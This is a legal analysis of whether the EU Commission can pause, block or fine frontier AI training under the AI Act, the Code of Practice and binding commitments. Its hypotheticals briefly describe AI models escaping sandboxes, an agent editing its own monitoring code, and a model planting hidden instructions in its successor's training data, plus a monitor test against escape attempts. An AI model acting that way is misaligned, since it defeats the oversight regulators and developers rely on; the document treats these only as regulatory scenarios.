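The legislature seems to have left Article 55 out deliberately. If the Commission could enforce the duty to mitigate risk through a compliance request, the evaluation required for a mitigation request would have little purpose. Article 55's duties are also much vaguer than a duty to keep documents, and it makes sense to test a model before telling the company how to manage the model's risks. The omission could still be a drafting slip, since Recital 164 refers to "the obligations" of model providers without distinguishing between them, but a recital cannot remove the evaluation requirement.

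This weakens the development-phase reading, under which a developer must mitigate systemic risks while still training a model. Even if a court accepted that reading, the Commission could not enforce the duty through a compliance request. It would first have to evaluate the unfinished model, or fine the company after the breach.

A compliance request could interrupt training only indirectly, most plausibly through copyright. Article 53 requires a provider's copyright policy to respect rightsholders' opt-outs from text and data mining. Suppose a company is further training a model already on the market, using books whose publishers have opted out. The Commission could request that the company remove the books, and the engineers might have to pause the run and return to an earlier checkpoint before restarting without them.

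### Could "mitigation measures" include a pause?

The Commission can request mitigation only on the basis of its own evaluation. Even alarming test results from the developer are not enough, nor is a leak or an outside laboratory's study. But the evaluation could be short, because the European Commission's *Article 92* page sets no minimum length, and the evaluators might only need to reproduce a result the developer had already found.

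The concern must also be about a systemic risk. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) criticises the Act's definition as too narrow because it covers only risks specific to the most advanced models. Large-scale discrimination or false information can come from many models. The narrow definition matters less for a frontier training run, but the developer could still argue that a dangerous ability is not "specific" to its model if older models have it too.

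#### The case for a pause

Article 93 does not limit the kind of mitigation the Commission can request. Article 3(2) defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, so a measure that lowers either one reduces the risk. If a training run is making a model better at designing pathogens, pausing the run prevents the risk from growing.

The structure of Article 93 also supports this reading. Requests to restrict, withdraw or recall a model already cover its supply, so mitigation requests must include measures inside the company, such as better security or changes to the model. Recital 164 likewise lists risk mitigation separately from those market measures. Article 55(1)(b) covers risks that stem from development, so it would be odd if the Commission could request mitigation of those risks but never ask the company to interrupt the activity that causes them.

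The argument from purpose is strongest when harm could occur before release. If a model is learning to break out of its test environment, or if thieves already have access to the company's servers, keeping the model off the market does not remove the danger.

#### The case against

Mitigating a risk usually means making an activity safer while it continues, for example by filtering the training data. An indefinite ban on training ends the activity, so it is hard to call mitigation. A two-week pause while the company repairs its security fits the term much more easily.

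Article 93 also names the most serious measures, and all of them concern the market. If the legislature had wanted to let the Commission stop development, it would probably have listed that power beside withdrawal and recall. The Commission could reply that a pause is often the milder measure. Pausing the 20,000-chip run from the earlier example for 30 days would leave 14.4 million chip-hours unused. At an assumed €2 per chip-hour, that is about €29 million, which the company with €36.5 billion in annual turnover takes in within seven hours. The delay to the launch could cost far more, but withdrawing a successful model would also lose the company existing customers. A pause can therefore be proportionate, but that does not show that the legislature authorised one.

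The most serious obstacle is Article 2(8), which excludes development before release from the whole Act, including Article 93. A general phrase such as "mitigation measures" can hardly override it. A company that ignored the request could also be fined, so the Commission would have to meet the Court's requirement that a penalty have a clear legal basis.

Recital 164 supports treating mitigation as more than a limit on supply, but its examples do not include training either.

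"Mitigation measures" can probably include a temporary pause in training that the Act already covers, such as further training of a marketed model. The phrase probably cannot extend the Act to the training of a new model.

A request to pause would also need more detail than Article 93 provides. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveys forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements to stop a system, and none fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when operation may resume. The paper covers AI systems already in operation, but the same questions arise for training. The Commission would have to identify the training run, tell the company to keep its checkpoints and logs, and explain what evidence would allow training to restart, because otherwise the pause could become a ban by default.

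### Restriction, withdrawal and recall

Article 93 applies the terms "withdrawal" and "recall" to models, but the European Commission's page of definitions covers them only for AI systems. A court would probably adapt the definitions to models. Withdrawal would then mean preventing a model already in the supply chain from reaching more customers, for example by removing it from a cloud provider's catalogue. Recall would mean returning the model to its provider or disabling it for organisations that already use it.

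For a model that customers reach through an API, the developer can do both in minutes, because the weights never left its servers. If the developer has published the weights, it can take down its own download page but cannot retrieve copies that others have already downloaded.

Both measures apply only if someone has supplied the model or is about to, and neither affects training. If a recall returns a model to its provider, the provider could resume training it immediately.

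The Commission might be able to prevent a launch with a market request. "Making available" includes the first supply of a model, and "restrict" can naturally apply to something that has not yet happened. The developer would object that it is not yet the provider of that model. This objection is weaker here than against a training halt, because the Act directly regulates launches in Europe.

On its face, a market request has fewer conditions than a mitigation request, but its effects are usually more severe. The measure must be "necessary and appropriate", but the request requires no evaluation and no finding that the provider broke a rule. Regulation 2019/1020 is stricter about ordinary products. Authorities withdraw or recall a product that presents a serious risk only where no other effective means can eliminate the risk, and they must base their decision on an assessment of the hazard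 and its likelihood. They cannot find a serious risk merely because a safer product exists. A court would probably apply similar standards to models, so the Commission could not have one withdrawn just because a competitor's model refuses more harmful requests.

Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier described the power similarly on 11 September. Asked about the incidents with OpenAI's agents, he said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary", according to Cornelißen. Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

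### When would a pause be necessary?

Any measure under Article 93 must be necessary and appropriate. In EU law, this normally means that the measure can achieve its aim, that no milder measure would work as well, and that its burden is not out of proportion to its benefit.

The Commission will often be unable to justify a training pause because a milder measure would work. If the danger arises only once customers can use the model, the company can keep training and delay the launch. If thieves might steal the weights, the company can move them to a more secure server. If the model learns a dangerous skill from certain data, the company can remove that data. The break-in at Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was testing its models, so stopping the tests would have removed that danger without pausing training.

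A pause is easier to justify if the company cannot protect the weights quickly enough, or if each further day of training makes an escape more likely and nobody knows which part of the training is responsible. The Commission would need evidence of either condition from inside the company.

Under Article 93(2), the AI Office may begin a structured dialogue with the provider before the Commission requests a measure. The dialogue could lead to a less burdensome solution, and the provider can use it to offer commitments that the Commission may then make binding.

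### The right to be heard

According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, a request for information must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. Article 92 sets similar requirements for requests for access to a model, but Article 93 has none. Article 94 partly fills this gap. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* page, model providers have the procedural rights in Article 18 of Regulation 2019/1020, adapted as necessary.

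*Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) requires an authority to state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the company how to challenge it. The company must have at least 10 working days to respond before the authority acts. In urgent cases the authority can act first, but must then hear the company as soon as possible and review the measure promptly. Orrick likewise describes the right to be heard as applying except in an emergency.

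The ordinary procedure is slow compared with a training run. In the earlier example of a 42-day run, the Commission received its second set of answers on day 21, assuming the company had notified it two weeks before the start. Ten working days take two weeks, so the Commission would have to announce its intended measure by day 28 to request it on the last day of the run. That would leave it one week to consult the Board, arrange access, test a checkpoint and write up its reasons. To pause the run before the last day, it would almost certainly have to rely on urgency.

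### Interim measures

An interim measure is a temporary order that an authority makes before it finishes its investigation. The AI Act contains no express power to order one against a model provider. In EU competition law, Article 8 of Regulation 1/2003 gives the Commission such a power for urgent cases in which competition could suffer serious and irreparable damage. Article 70 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, gives it a similar power if users risk serious damage. Both laws require a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight, and both limit the order to a specified period, which the Commission can extend.

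The Commission has tried to give itself a comparable power over models in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August. Article 5(3) lets it order interim measures before it opens proceedings for a fine. To do so, it must make a prima facie finding of an infringement and show urgency because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects. It can, for example, prevent a model from being made available on the market. Unlike competition law and the Digital Services Act, Article 5(3) does not require the Commission to limit the order to a specified period.

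Those who commented on the draft of this provision in April disagreed about it. CCIA Europe (2026), which represents technology companies, wanted the Commission to remove the provision. It argued that EU law provides for such measures only against AI systems, that an order against a model could disrupt many products built on it, and that the order might be technically unworkable for open-source models. If the provision stayed, CCIA Europe wanted it to include a right to be heard and require evidence of a "direct and immediate" risk.

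In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) supported the power as an application of the precautionary principle, because failures in a model can spread quickly to the companies and people who use it. He asked the Commission to confirm that it could also act against models already on the market, and to let it order interim measures after proceedings had begun. The Commission kept the power but adopted neither suggestion. The missing right to be heard matters less than CCIA Europe feared, because Article 94 applies anyway.

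#### Is the power valid?

The objection that the Commission exceeded its authority is serious. The Court held in *Parliament v Commission* (2014) that an implementing act can set out the details of a law but cannot amend or supplement it. The Commission adopted the regulation under Articles 92(6) and 101(6) of the AI Act, which let it set detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may lead to a fine. A power to keep a model off the market goes well beyond either subject.

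The Commission could answer that it already has that power under Article 93(1)(c), and that Article 94 lets it act before a hearing in urgent cases. On this view, the implementing regulation only describes how to use an existing power quickly. But that reading would make Article 5(3) of the regulation redundant, because Article 5(2) already confirms that the Commission can use its Article 93 powers before opening proceedings.

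The Commission has a better argument in *Camera Care* (1980). The competition regulation then in force contained no express power to order interim measures, but the Court accepted that the Commission had one, because its power to end infringements could otherwise become ineffective. Article 93 could likewise become ineffective if a model causes serious harm while officials are still preparing a request. The Court later limited this power in *Ford* (1984), holding that an interim measure must stay within what the final decision could order.

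Together, these cases suggest that a court would uphold an urgent order if the Commission could have requested the same measure under Article 93, and annul it otherwise. If so, the Commission could block a launch quickly, but it could halt training only where a mitigation request could also do so.

#### A hidden training run

Article 5(3) seems to offer another way to stop training, because it gives blocking a model's supply only as an example of an interim measure. Suppose a whistleblower reveals on day 20 that a company is training a frontier model for the EU market and has not notified the Commission. Failure to notify is the clearest breach a developer can commit before release. The Commission could make a prima facie finding of that breach, point to the dangers of an unknown frontier model, and order a pause until it has examined the run.

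This probably would not work for more than a few days, because the company could end the breach by sending the notice, which might take an afternoon. Under *Ford*, an interim measure also cannot go beyond what the final decision could order, which for a missed notice would be a fine.

It is also unclear what would happen if the company ignored an interim order, because Article 101 does not list that breach as a ground for a fine. The Commission might have to repeat the order as a request under Article 93 or base a fine on the underlying infringement.

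### Four developers

The table applies these powers to four situations. Its middle column includes blocking a launch that has not happened yet.

| Situation | Can the Commission keep the model off the EU market? | Can it halt the training? |
|---|---|---|
| A marketed model in further training | Yes, if necessary and appropriate | Probably, for a limited pause |
| A finished model in internal use only | Arguably | No training is left to halt, but it might restrict the model's use in training others |
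| A new model in mid-training, from a company that sells others in the EU | Arguably, by blocking the launch | Unlikely |
| A model from a developer with nothing on the EU market | No | No |

#### A marketed model in further training

Suppose a company has sold a 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP model in the Union since January and is now improving it with reinforcement learning. The Commission's experts test the latest checkpoint and find that it can guide a novice through making a pathogen, which the version on sale cannot do. The Article 2(8) exclusion no longer covers the training because the model is already on the market. The Commission has carried out the evaluation required for a mitigation request, and it has a serious concern.

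The Commission would still have to show that a pause is necessary. If biology tasks are causing the problem, it should first ask the company to remove them and continue training on the rest. If the company agrees to keep the checkpoint from customers and can protect it against theft, a pause becomes hard to justify. But if the ability keeps growing and nobody can identify the cause, a pause of a few weeks would more likely than not survive a court challenge, though an indefinite ban probably would not.

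The Commission's position is weaker if the company is training version 2 from the original base model, because a court might treat version 2 as a new model. It is weaker still if the company begins a new pre-training run, because a request about the marketed model would not cover that run, even if the company moved the same chips and staff to it.

The company could not regain the Article 2(8) exclusion by withdrawing the marketed model from Europe. The exclusion covers activity before a model is placed on the market, and the company placed this one on the market in January. But a withdrawal would make it harder for the Commission to show that further training creates a systemic risk at Union level.

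#### A finished model in internal use only

Suppose a company has finished a model and lets its staff in Paris use it as a research agent, but doesn't sell it to anyone. Article 93 applies only if this internal use counts as placing the model on the market. That is easier to argue if the whole company uses the model than if only researchers do.

If the argument succeeds, a recall may fit, because recalling an AI system includes taking it out of service or disabling its use, and the company would be both provider and deployer. After an evaluation, the Commission could also request a narrower measure, such as removing the agent's permission to start training runs or edit its own monitoring code. That could slow work on the next model considerably if the agent runs most of the experiments.

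The AI Office has a firmer legal basis for urgent action under its separate powers over AI systems. CCIA Europe accepts that EU law provides for interim measures against systems. According to a Council of the EU document on the Omnibus proposal, the Commission would use the measures in Regulation 2019/1020 as specified in an implementing act. The Commission has since drafted procedural rules for cases involving AI systems. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) responds to that draft. But the AI Office would still have to identify a rule that the research agent breaks.

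#### A new model in mid-training

In this case, the company already sells models in France and Germany and is on day 25 of pre-training a new one. This is the most important of the four cases because most frontier runs fit this pattern. The company is clearly a provider, and the opening words of Article 93 let the Commission make requests to "providers", without the qualifier "of the model concerned".

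The Commission could rely on this wording to argue that Article 93 covers the whole company. But it can request mitigation only after an evaluation of a particular model has revealed a risk. If the Commission has evaluated only the marketed model, it can request measures against the risk from that model. Some of these could affect the new run without amounting to a general halt. If the marketed model is inserting hidden instructions into training data it writes for its successor, the Commission might ask the company to stop using the model to write that data. If both models share a poorly secured server, the Commission could ask the company to secure it.

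To halt the training run itself, the Commission would have to persuade a court that Article 92 lets it evaluate an unreleased model, and that a mitigation request can cover training that Article 2(8) appears to exclude from the Act. The chance that both arguments succeed is probably no better than one in five, even though a court that accepted the first would be more open to the second.

The Commission would do better to announce that it will block the launch unless the company deals with the danger. The company might then stop training a model it could not sell in Europe, or finish training it and sell it elsewhere.

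#### A developer with nothing on the EU market

Suppose a company in Texas sells only to American customers, has no staff in Europe and is training a model at a hundred times the compute threshold. It is not a provider under Article 3(3), because it has not placed a model on the Union market. The Commission therefore cannot address a request to the company under Article 93, and the interim measures in the implementing regulation also apply only to providers.

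A serious risk to people in Europe would not change this, even if someone stole the weights and used them against a European hospital. If the company later planned a European launch, it would have to notify the Commission. The Commission would then have at most the powers it has over the new model in mid-training, and its position would be weaker because the company has no other model on the EU market.

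## Can a developer's promise to stop training become binding?

The Commission would struggle to order a company to stop training a new model, but the company can agree to stop. It can do so in general terms by signing the Code of Practice, in which signatories promise not to continue developing a model whose risks are unacceptable. Most leading Western developers have signed the Code, but it has little legal force of its own. A company can also offer the Commission a specific commitment. The Commission can make that commitment binding under Article 93(3), although it may find a breach hard to punish.

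### The promise in the Code

Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The promise is in Measure 4.2 of its chapter on models with systemic risk, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces. Signatories "will only proceed with the development" of a model, or with its release or use, if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable.

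If the risks are unacceptable, or the company can foresee that they soon will be, it must take appropriate measures before proceeding. The listed measures are keeping the model off the market or restricting, withdrawing or recalling it as necessary, adding safety or security mitigations, and assessing the risks again. The list does not include pausing a training run, but it is not exhaustive, because the words "in particular" introduce it. A company that may develop the model further only after taking these measures also presumably has to pause until it has taken them.

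A developer could reply that it may keep training a model it does not release, because Measure 4.2 refers to development, release "and/or" use. This is reasonable if the danger arises only once customers have access. It is much less convincing if the model might escape or be stolen during training, because signatories accept that the Code's measures should be interpreted in light of their aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk.

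### When does a signatory have to check?

Measure 1.2 requires signatories to assess risk continuously throughout the model's lifecycle, and the chapter's first recital expressly includes development before release. Most of these assessments can be light, such as automated tests at trigger points the signatory chooses, for example after a certain amount of time or training compute. Signatories must do a full assessment, including a formal decision on whether the risks are acceptable, at least before placing the model on the market.

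Suppose the company with the 42-day run sets a trigger point every 5 × 10^24 FLOP. It would test the model about every six days, or seven times before pre-training ends. If the third test, on day 18, shows that the model is unexpectedly good at designing pathogens, the company must look more closely or move to a full assessment. If that assessment finds the risk unacceptable, Measure 4.2 applies and the company should stop.

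But if the light tests miss the danger, the company can finish training without formally deciding whether the risks are acceptable. This could easily happen, because tests of unfinished models are unreliable.

### Who decides what is acceptable?

Under Measure 4.1 of the Code, each company defines its own measurable risk tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. It must add a safety margin to allow for problems such as tests underestimating the model's abilities, and explain why its criteria keep the risk acceptable. The Code does not set a common level of risk at which all signatories must stop, so two companies could get the same test result and only one would pause.

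The company sets out these criteria in its Safety and Security Framework. It must also state there whether input from outsiders, including governments, influences its decisions to proceed, but it may answer that it does not. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy within five business days after the company confirms the Framework, but has no veto. The company must confirm its Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission of a model and at least two weeks before release. A newcomer that notifies on day 26 of the 42-day run could therefore confirm its first Framework on day 54, twelve days after pre-training ends.

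The AI Office learns even later why the company continued development. Measure 7.2 requires the company to explain how it decided to proceed, but the explanation is part of a report due shortly before release.

According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), signatories must also assign responsibility within the company for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, and give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power. A company would make its promise to stop training much more credible if it also gave one of these people the authority to pause a run.

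### Who has signed?

The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed it would concern only about 5 to 15 companies. Most of the obvious candidates have signed the code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which contains Measure 4.2.

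Meta refused to sign the Code. Kroet (2025) reported that the company considered it a restriction on innovation. According to the European Commission, Meta has since signed a different code, on marking AI-generated content, but that code does not cover training halts. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are also not listed as signatories of the Code that Meta refused.

### What is the signature worth in law?

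Article 55(2), reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, lets providers rely on a code of practice to show that they meet their systemic-risk duties. Providers that do not follow an approved code must show "alternative adequate means of compliance". Meta can therefore stay outside the Code and comply by other means, which need not include a promise about development.

The Commission and the European Artificial Intelligence Board have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with the Act. But the Code's objectives, quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, state that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A company that breaks the Code also does not automatically break the Act. To fine a signatory that kept training despite an unacceptable risk, the Commission would have to prove a breach of Article 55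 itself. If the duties in Article 55 begin only at release, as seems most likely, there may be no breach to prove while the company is still training a new model.

The signature still has some practical effect. The Future of Life Institute notes that the Commission intends to focus its enforcement against signatories on whether they follow the Code, so a company that ignored Measure 4.2 could expect questions from the Commission. The Commission must also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. This would normally help a signatory, but it is unlikely to help one that ignored Measure 4.2.

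Article 56 lets the Commission approve a code by implementing act and give it "general validity" in the Union, as the Future of Life Institute quotes it. The article does not specify what effect this has. General validity might require Meta, too, to measure itself against the Code. But an implementing act cannot add to the law it implements, so approval could not turn Measure 4.2 into an independent ban on training.

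### From dialogue to decision

Under Article 93(3), the provider of a model with systemic risk can offer commitments during a structured dialogue with the AI Office to implement mitigation measures against a systemic risk at Union level. The Commission may then adopt a decision that makes the commitments binding and closes the matter.

The Commission can accept a commitment without first carrying out an evaluation, which it must do before requesting mitigation. This could save weeks in a training run that lasts only six. If the company reported the alarming test of day 18 and offered a pause the next day, the Commission could in principle accept the offer before the run was half over.

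The content of the commitment could come from the Code, whose signatories have already promised in general terms not to proceed if the risk is unacceptable. The AI Office could ask a signatory to repeat that promise for one model and one danger, and the company would find this awkward to refuse. But the company would have to make the offer in a structured dialogue, since Article 93(3) does not cover assurances given in informal talks.

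The Commission does not appear to have made any commitments binding by early December 2026. It was still collecting facts in November, when it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had experienced and how they had changed their safety practices in response, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

### Can a commitment go further than an order?

Christoph compares Article 93(3) to the commitments procedure in EU competition law, where a company can end an investigation by offering to change its behaviour. The Court of Justice of the European Union gave the leading judgment on that procedure in *Commission v Alrosa Company Ltd* (2010).

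In 2002 De Beers and Alrosa, then the world's two largest suppliers of rough diamonds, notified the Commission of an agreement under which De Beers would buy $800 million of diamonds a year from Alrosa for five years. The Commission opened proceedings, and the companies jointly offered to reduce the sales in stages to $275 million in 2010 and cap them there. The Commission did not accept this offer. In January 2006 De Beers alone offered to buy no diamonds from Alrosa from 2009 onward, and the Commission made that offer binding within a month.

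Alrosa, which had lost its largest rival as a customer, challenged the decision in the General Court, the lower of the two EU courts. The General Court annulled it in 2007, partly because it considered a complete ban on dealings manifestly disproportionate. The Court of Justice reversed that judgment, holding that the Commission only has to check that commitments address the problems it has identified, and need not compare them with the measures it would have imposed. Companies that offer commitments knowingly accept that these may go beyond what the Commission could order.

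#### Further training of a marketed model

*Alrosa* should apply fairly well to a model that is already on the market, because the Act covers the model's further training. An order to halt that training indefinitely would probably fail for lack of necessity, but a developer's commitment to halt it could well survive, as De Beers's permanent promise did.

Cengiz (2011) argued that the lenient review in *Alrosa* gives too little protection against misuse of the Commission's powers. *Best and even better practices in commitment procedures after Alrosa* explains that the General Court had wanted an almost full proportionality review because the Commission makes commitments binding by a unilateral act. Similarly, the Commission could threaten to withdraw an AI model to obtain a training pause that no court would let it impose. A court concerned about this might apply a stricter test under the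 AI Act, and *Alrosa* does not rule that out.

#### A new training run

A promise to stop training a new model is harder to make binding, because Article 2(8) probably excludes that training from the Act. In *Alrosa*, nobody doubted that competition law applied to De Beers's purchases, but the parties disagreed about how far a remedy could go. The judgment therefore shows that consent can justify a stricter remedy, but not that it can extend a law to something outside its scope. The Union has only the powers that its member states have given it in the Treaties, and a company cannot add to them by agreeing to a decision.

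The Commission could answer that Article 93(3) depends on the risk a commitment addresses, not the activity the company agrees to change. If a marketed model plants hidden instructions in its successor's training data, pausing the successor's training would mitigate a risk that stems from the marketed model. That commitment would more likely than not survive a legal challenge. If the risk comes only from the new model, the commitment has perhaps a one-in-three chance of surviving, which is still better than the chance for an order.

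The question might never reach a court. The company has only two months to challenge the decision, and it would look odd attacking its own recent offer. After the deadline, the decision normally stands even if a court would have annulled it. Third parties can sue, as Alrosa did, but they must show that the decision concerns them directly and individually. A cloud company whose chips stood idle would find that difficult, and it might not care if the developer kept paying for them.

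### A pause until a safeguard passes a test

Suppose a company continues training a model that is already on the market by having it carry out long computer tasks. During one task, the model finds a way out of its sandbox. The company stops the run and offers the Commission a commitment to build a monitor, a separate program that tracks the model's actions and cuts its connection if it tries to escape.

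A promise to "pause training until adequate safeguards are in place" would be nearly useless, because the company would decide what is adequate. A better commitment might read:

> The company will not update the weights of model M or any copy of it, on hardware it owns or rents, until monitor X has caught all 300 escape attempts in a test run by an evaluator the Commission has approved. It will keep the last checkpoint and all training logs. It may run the model for this test.

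A monitor that missed 1% of attempts would have about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of catching all 300. A perfect score is therefore good evidence that the true miss rate is below 1%, but only if the evaluator's attempts resemble what the model would try. The model will also become more capable when training resumes, so the company should promise to repeat the test at intervals.

Under this wording, the company could still use the same chips to pre-train a different model. The Commission could ask for a promise about that too, but the legal basis for that request would again be doubtful. A pause also does not reduce the risk that the model's weights will be stolen. Signatories of the Code have to keep protecting the weights until they publish or securely delete them.

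#### How would the Commission know?

Electricity use would reveal little about whether a company had stopped training, because the company would probably move the idle chips to other work. The company could give the Commission a cryptographic hash of the last checkpoint, a short code that changes if any of the weights change. When training resumes, the evaluator can use the hash to check that the company is starting from the same weights. To check that nobody trained a copy elsewhere in the meantime, the evaluator would also need records of every large job on the company's computers, including rented ones.

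The European Commission's implementing regulation provides for companies to share information in real or near-real time, so the job records could go to the AI Office as a live feed. When the Commission evaluates a model, it can also ask for as much access as the company's own employees have, including to the infrastructure that hosts the model. The company could agree to both the feed and the access in its commitment, which would avoid a dispute about whether the Commission could demand them.

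Someone would still have to read the records. Uuk describes an open letter in which three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, urged the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims, such as those about their use of compute. The AI Office's unit is small, so it would have to leave most of this checking to outside evaluators.

#### How does the pause end?

Article 93(3) contains no procedure for changing or ending a commitment. The implementing regulation covers only cases where the Commission wants to reopen proceedings, for example because the company gave misleading information or the risk has changed significantly. It gives the company no right to ask to be released from its commitment.

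The commitment therefore needs a clause that lets the company resume training. For example, the company could resume ten working days after it submits a successful test report, unless the Commission objects with reasons. It could also reserve the right to propose a different safeguard if the monitor keeps failing. Without such a clause, a company whose monitor never passed would have agreed to a permanent ban on this training, and *Alrosa* suggests that the courts might hold it to that.

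### What if the company resumes early?

A decision that makes a commitment binding has legal force, but the Act does not expressly provide a penalty for breaking the commitment. Article 101 lists four grounds for a fine, and breach of a commitment is not one of them. Competition law, by contrast, expressly allows the Commission to fine a company for breaching a binding commitment.

The Commission could argue that the company "failed to comply with a measure requested under Article 93". The company would reply that it offered the pause and nobody requested it. The implementing regulation refers to "measures requested pursuant to Article 93(3)", although that paragraph doesn't provide for requests. This suggests the Commission doesn't distinguish sharply between a request and a commitment, but an implementing regulation cannot create a new ground for a fine.

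Another ground for a penalty is any infringement of "the relevant provisions" of the Act. The Future of Life Institute thinks these probably include the general duty to cooperate with the Commission in Article 53(3), and a company that secretly breaks a binding commitment is plainly not cooperating. The argument is plausible, but it takes several steps, and the Court requires a clear legal basis for a penalty.

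The Commission could also return to the original problem. For the marketed model in the example, it could fine the company for failing to mitigate the risk as Article 55 requires, or evaluate the model and request the same pause as a mitigation measure. Dragging out the dialogue would not protect the company, because the Commission has five years to impose a fine, and an invitation to a structured dialogue restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years. For a new model, however, both options again face the Article 2(8) obstacle. A promise to pause a new training run could therefore be binding without carrying its own penalty.

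Two precautions would make such a promise easier to enforce:

- The Commission could collect the monitoring data through formal requests under Article 91. A company that resumed training in secret would then have to send false or incomplete records, which is an express ground for a fine.
- The company could promise not to release in the Union any version that it trained in breach of the pause. The Commission's powers over release are much firmer than its powers over training.

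### Why would a company offer this?

Companies have little reason to promise to stop training if the Commission cannot order them to. If a developer's lawyers are confident that a new training run is outside the Act, they will advise it to refuse and keep training. A pause also lets competitors catch up, because a commitment under Article 93(3) binds only the company that makes it.

But companies in a dialogue with the Commission compare the pause with everything else that might happen to them, not only with an order to pause. The Commission might be able to block the new model's launch, and it can act against models the company already sells in Europe. A company with billions in European sales might gladly accept a 30-day pause, which cost about €29 million in computing time in the earlier example, in return for a decision that closes the matter. After the Commission turned down De Beers's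 first offer, the company gave up far more.

The objection holds for a company that sells nothing in Europe, which cannot use Article 93(3) because it is not a provider. Other companies will mostly offer short pauses tied to tests they expect to pass, and they might have made many of these pauses anyway. A binding commitment still has some value, because it makes it harder for management to end a pause early if a competitor announces a new model.

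## Can fines and loss of the EU market stop a training run indirectly?

If a developer refuses to promise a pause in training, the Commission can still fine it and keep some of its models off the European market. Either could be expensive, so the developer might stop a training run even though nobody can order it to. Whether it would depends on what the Commission may lawfully do and on how the cost to the developer compares with the sums at stake in frontier training.

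### What the Commission can fine

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that acted intentionally or negligently. The text published by the European Commission lists four grounds, each of which could arise during a training run:

| Ground for a fine | Example during training | How the company avoids the fine |
|---|---|---|
| Infringing the relevant provisions of the Act | It never notified the Commission of the run | Send the notice |
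| Withholding information, or giving false or incomplete answers | It hides the size of the run | Answer fully |
| Ignoring a measure requested under Article 93 | It keeps training a marketed model after a request to pause | Pause |
| Refusing access for an evaluation | It won't let experts test a checkpoint | Give them access |

Only the third example involves stopping training, and the Commission can fine a company for not complying with a request only if the request was lawful. The Commission probably cannot request a pause in a new pre-training run, so it probably cannot fine a company for continuing one. In the other three cases, the company can do what the Act requires and keep training.

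The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. When setting the amount, it must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and the fine must be proportionate. If a provider sent a notice three weeks late, the Commission could not impose the maximum fine on the grounds that officials were worried about the model.

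A company might argue that it did not break the Act intentionally or negligently, because its lawyers had told it that the Act did not apply. In *Schenker* (2013), a competition case, the Court of Justice held that legal advice does not excuse a company that could not have been unaware that its conduct was anticompetitive. Developers have a better excuse, because the Commission has made conflicting statements about their duties during training.

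Timing is a bigger problem. The Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and, under its implementing regulation, allow at least 21 days for a reply. If the findings arrived on day 20 of the 42-day run, the reply would be due on day 41, and officials would still have to study it and write a decision. Real cases take much longer. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and imposed its first fine, €120 million, two years later.

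The company can then challenge the fine in court. The EU courts have unlimited jurisdiction over these fines, so they can cancel, reduce or increase them.

### Does refusing information cost less?

Christoph gives a lower ceiling, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for companies that refuse information or deny access to a model. This appears to be a mistake, because Article 101 has one ceiling for all four grounds. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* places the 1% tier in Article 99(5), which covers incorrect, incomplete or misleading information given to national authorities or notified bodies, the organisations that certify high-risk systems.

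The AI Office uses the 1% tier of fines only when it supervises AI systems. Under the Omnibus of the European Parliament and Council, a company that misleads the Office about a system faces the 1% ceiling in Article 99(5). Even then, a company that defies a formal decision demanding information faces the 3% tier.

With a 1% ceiling on fines for refusing to answer, a company hiding a training run could risk a smaller fine by refusing than it would for the breach its answer would reveal. Article 101 sets the same ceiling for both, so the company gains nothing by refusing, provided the Commission was entitled to ask.

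### How much is 3%?

Christoph puts the maximum fine for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion. Specialist AI developers face much smaller fines because the ceiling depends on turnover, and theirs is low compared with what they spend.

OpenAI's audited accounts show 2025 revenue of $13.07 billion, according to RTTNews' *OpenAI Revenue Surges To $13 Bln, But Losses Continue To Mount*, so its maximum fine, at 3%, is about $392 million. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was nearly $4.6 billion, according to a Reuters account of its draft prospectus cited in Dina's (2026) *'We must pay Google the difference'*, so its maximum fine is about $138 million.

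Both amounts are well above the computing cost of the 42-day run in the earlier example. Its 20,000 chips would use about 20 million chip-hours, or €40 million at €2 each. But the largest current runs probably cost far more, and developers rarely publish the price of a single run. Annual spending gives a rough idea of the scale:

- TechSpot reports that $10.59 billion of OpenAI's research and development spending in 2025 went to Microsoft. The maximum fine equals about 13 days of these payments.
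- Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure in 2025, so its maximum fine equals about a week of that spending. This figure overstates the cost of training because it also includes the cost of serving customers.

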